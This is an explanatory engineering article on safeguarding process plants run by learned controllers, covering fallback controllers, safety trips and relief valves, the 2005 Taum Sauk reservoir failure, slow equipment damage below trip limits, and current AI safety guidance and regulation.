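A careless handover to the fallback controller can upset the process it is meant to protect. Many simple controllers use the sum of past errors to set how far a valve opens. If the pressure has been above the fallback's setpoint for hours while the fallback was idle, that sum may be huge, and the fallback will shut the feed valve abruptly when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by making the idle controller track the actual valve position, so that it starts from there.

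The move to the fallback target should be faster than the learned controller's rate cap allows. At 1 t/h per hour, reducing the feed from 104 to 100 t/h takes four hours, and the vessel is over its limit throughout. It makes sense to apply the strict cap only to moves towards the limit, and to allow moves away from it at a faster rate that the downstream equipment can tolerate.

The learned controller should then stay off until someone finds the cause. If it automatically regains control once the pressure is normal, it will probably command 104 t/h again, and the plant will cycle between the two controllers.

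Operators also have to be able to run the plant without the learned controller. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators need during a failure, and recommends written procedures and training to maintain them. It also advises owners to specify in the vendor contract when AI features can be disabled, and to keep the operator in control of the switch. Running a planned shift on the fallback every month or so would test both the equipment and the people, including whether the old loops still work at feed rates the plant has reached only since the learned controller was installed.

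### Trips and relief valves

A safety instrumented system is the separate system that carries out a trip. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires enough separation from ordinary control that a control failure can't disable the trip. If a gauge's failure could both drive the pressure up and disable the trip, the owner may share the gauge between the two systems only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

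The standard grades each safety function by its probability of failing when needed. Level 1 allows a probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. For a simple trip without redundancy or self-checks, the average probability is roughly

λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. With one such failure per 100 years and a test every year, the result is 0.005, which meets level 2. By comparison, IEC 61511 lets engineers credit a protective function in the ordinary control system with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. A feed cap in the local controller is therefore useful but can't replace a trip.

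Even without changing the trip, a learned controller can weaken this protection by running the vessel closer to its limit, so that the trip is needed more often. If the trip is needed once in ten years and has a failure probability of 0.005, it fails to act about once in 2,000 years. If it is needed every year, it fails about once in 200 years. Engineers should count trips and near-trips after the controller goes live and compare them with the rate assumed in the hazard study.

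Process safety time is the interval between a fault and the harm it would cause if the safety system did nothing. Suppose a vessel loses its cooling at 11.7 bar, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute, and engineers count the opening of the relief valve at 14.0 bar as the harm. The process safety time is then 4.6 minutes. The pressure reaches the trip setting of 13.0 bar after 2.6 minutes. If the safety system's sensor, logic and valve take another 90 seconds to stop the rise, the pressure peaks at 13.75 bar.

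Now suppose the vessel is at 12.4 bar when the cooling fails, and the extra feed makes the pressure rise by 0.8 bar a minute. The interval shrinks to two minutes. The trip still triggers at 13.0 bar and takes 90 seconds, by which time the pressure would be 14.2 bar, so the relief valve opens first. The trip has met its specification, but that specification was based on different operating conditions.

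A spring-loaded relief valve needs no gauge, software or power, because pressure pushes it open. That makes it the protection least exposed to corrupted data, but it can still clog. Engineers size it for particular emergencies at particular flow rates, so they need to recheck its size before a learned controller may raise the feed.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

Two protective systems can both fail even if they use different sensors, as happened at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri. The plant pumped water to a hilltop reservoir when demand was low and released it to generate power. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir and the embankment collapsed. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that more than a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain, knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children.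 The pumps followed fixed rules and operators' commands, not a learned controller.

The federal regulator's independent panel traced the overfilling to the level instruments (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*). Pressure sensors near the bottom measured the depth of water above them. In 2004 the owner, AmerenUE, installed a new liner and chose not to pierce it with anchor bolts, so the pipes holding the sensors were only loosely supported. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways, which lifted the sensors and made them read low. The table compares the relevant levels that morning.

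| Elevation (feet) | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1598.0 | Top of the wall beside the backup probes |
| 1597.7 | Upper backup probe, and the panel's upper estimate of the water level |
| 1597.4 | Lower backup probe |
| 1597.0 | Lowest point of the wall |
| 1594.0 | Reading at which the last pump would have stopped automatically |
| 1593.7 | Reading when an operator stopped the last pump |

The backup probes worked on a different principle, completing an electrical circuit when water touched them. The panel considered them a good second line of defence in concept, and they passed every test after the failure. But the wall had settled unevenly, and the upper probe was higher than 33 of its sections. AmerenUE had also changed the logic so that both probes, instead of either one, had to be wet for 60 seconds before the pumps stopped, and the water spilled over the low sections before that could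 happen.

The two systems were independent in that the sensors' fault did not affect the probes, but they shared a mistake about the wall. Hendron and colleagues found that the people making key design and installation decisions did not know the wall's lowest elevation to within a foot. A calculation like λT/2 would have missed this, because it covers equipment failures and assumes that the trip setting is right. The corresponding check for the vessel is to derive the trip setting again from the design documents and test it with real pressure, not just an electrical signal.

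The case also shows that a persistent measurement error can look normal. The reading of 1593.7 feet was no higher than readings on many earlier days that month. A monitor that checked only for unusually high level readings would not have raised an alarm, and a controller trained on those records would have learned that the level was safe.

Other evidence pointed to the error in the level sensors. A pressure gauge in the power plant, connected to the reservoir through the water tunnel, had agreed closely with the sensors the previous winter, but on the morning before the collapse it read 4.2 feet higher than they did. That evening, the level reading stayed flat for about 12 minutes while both pumps were running, which should have raised the water about two feet. A simple mass balance, comparing the level reading with the pumped volume, would have exposed the error hours before the overflow.

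Staff had known for weeks that something was wrong. In September they found one of three sensors reading a foot off from the other two, removed it from the average and added 0.4 feet to the result. The remaining two could move in the same way, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were accurate. In October, after noticing that the pipes had moved, AmerenUE lowered the automatic stop by two feet to 1594. But the sensors were reading 4.2 feet low and the wall was as low as 1597.0, so the stop had to be at 1592.8 or below to prevent overflow, and even 1592.8 left no margin for waves. The Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems* reports that a vice president later said managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough.

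The reservoir also had no spillway, the equivalent of a relief valve. Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure. However, one built for the original pumps would have been 18% too small after 1999, when new parts raised each pump's maximum flow from 2,450 to 3,000 cubic feet per second.

### Damage below the trip

Trips and relief valves protect against sudden danger but not against slow damage between the safe operating limit and the trip point. The stress in the vessel's wall is about 3% higher at 12.4 bar than at 12.0 bar, so the extra pressure alone may do little harm. Small temperature errors can do much more harm.

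Creep is the slow stretching of hot metal under load. Engineers often estimate the time to rupture, t hours, with the Larson–Miller relation. For a given steel at a given stress,

T (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

where T is the temperature in kelvin. Suppose a furnace tube would last 100,000 hours at 550 °C, or about 11 years. If a thermocouple reads 10 °C low and the controller holds a displayed 550 °C, the tube lasts only about 50,000 hours. A trip set at 600 °C would never act.

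Corrosion can also speed up unnoticed. If a pipe has 3 mm of spare metal and loses 0.1 mm a year, inspectors may reasonably plan to return in ten years. But if the controller chooses a target that makes the process hotter or more acidic, and the loss rises to 0.5 mm a year, the spare metal will be gone in six years, before the next inspection. Fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, depends on how often and how far conditions swing. For many welded joints, doubling the swing in stress does roughly eight times the damage per cycle, so a controller that keeps adjusting its targets can wear out equipment even if its average target is right.

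The oil and chemical industries manage this kind of damage with integrity operating windows. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021) defines these as limits on variables that can affect the equipment's integrity if the plant stays outside the limits for a set period. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) describes three categories of limits. Equipment deteriorates within hours or days beyond a critical limit, and within weeks or months beyond a standard limit. Informational limits help engineers track longer-term damage.

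A learned controller's fixed constraints should include the critical and standard limits and a count of the hours spent beyond each one. Staying within the limits is not enough. Inspectioneering points out that damage there should be predictable, but it can still be fast. An optimiser tends to hold a variable at the edge of its window all year. If operators used to run a tube at 540 °C, holding it at 550 °C would cut its life by about half, even if 550 °C is permitted.

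The windows also rely on the plant's instruments. With the thermocouple that reads 10 °C low, the log would show no time above 550 °C. Inspection avoids this problem because inspectors examine the metal itself. They measure wall thickness with ultrasound, check whether tubes have swollen, or look for cracks. Owners should bring the next inspection forward after a learned controller changes the operating conditions, since the old schedule was based on the old targets. If inspectors then find more damage than they expected from the records, staff should check the instruments for errors as well as assessing the metal.

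### What rules and standards ask of AI near safety functions

In its December 2025 guidance, CISA asks owners to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control, for instance when the AI performs too poorly. It also tells them to add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident-response procedures. CISA advises that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants, and it holds people responsible for safety. The guidance is voluntary, and CISA acknowledges that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards such plants require.

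Standards for AI in safety functions are unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes risks and methods. It distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. This vessel needs the second arrangement, with a conventional trip guarding against a learned controller. A technical specification with the same title, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements for both arrangements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The specification's part on practical examples was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

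EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a European Union law from July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, exempts machinery from the technical duties that the AI Act places on high-risk systems. Articles 2 and 3 of the new law instead require the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI safety components to the Machinery Regulation. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises that until specific standards exist, manufacturers may use those developed under the AI Act and must base their risk assessments on current technical standards.

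Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that, under the change, binding rules written for AI no longer apply directly to AI that protects workers. How much protection is lost will depend on what the Commission adds. Machinery is also only part of a process plant, and EU law regulates pressure vessels separately. The AI Act still treats AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk in their own right. Duties for such stand-alone systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). A controller that only chooses feed targets may not count as a safety component under any of these rules. If it doesn't, the plant's own hazard study has to establish which independent safeguards are needed.
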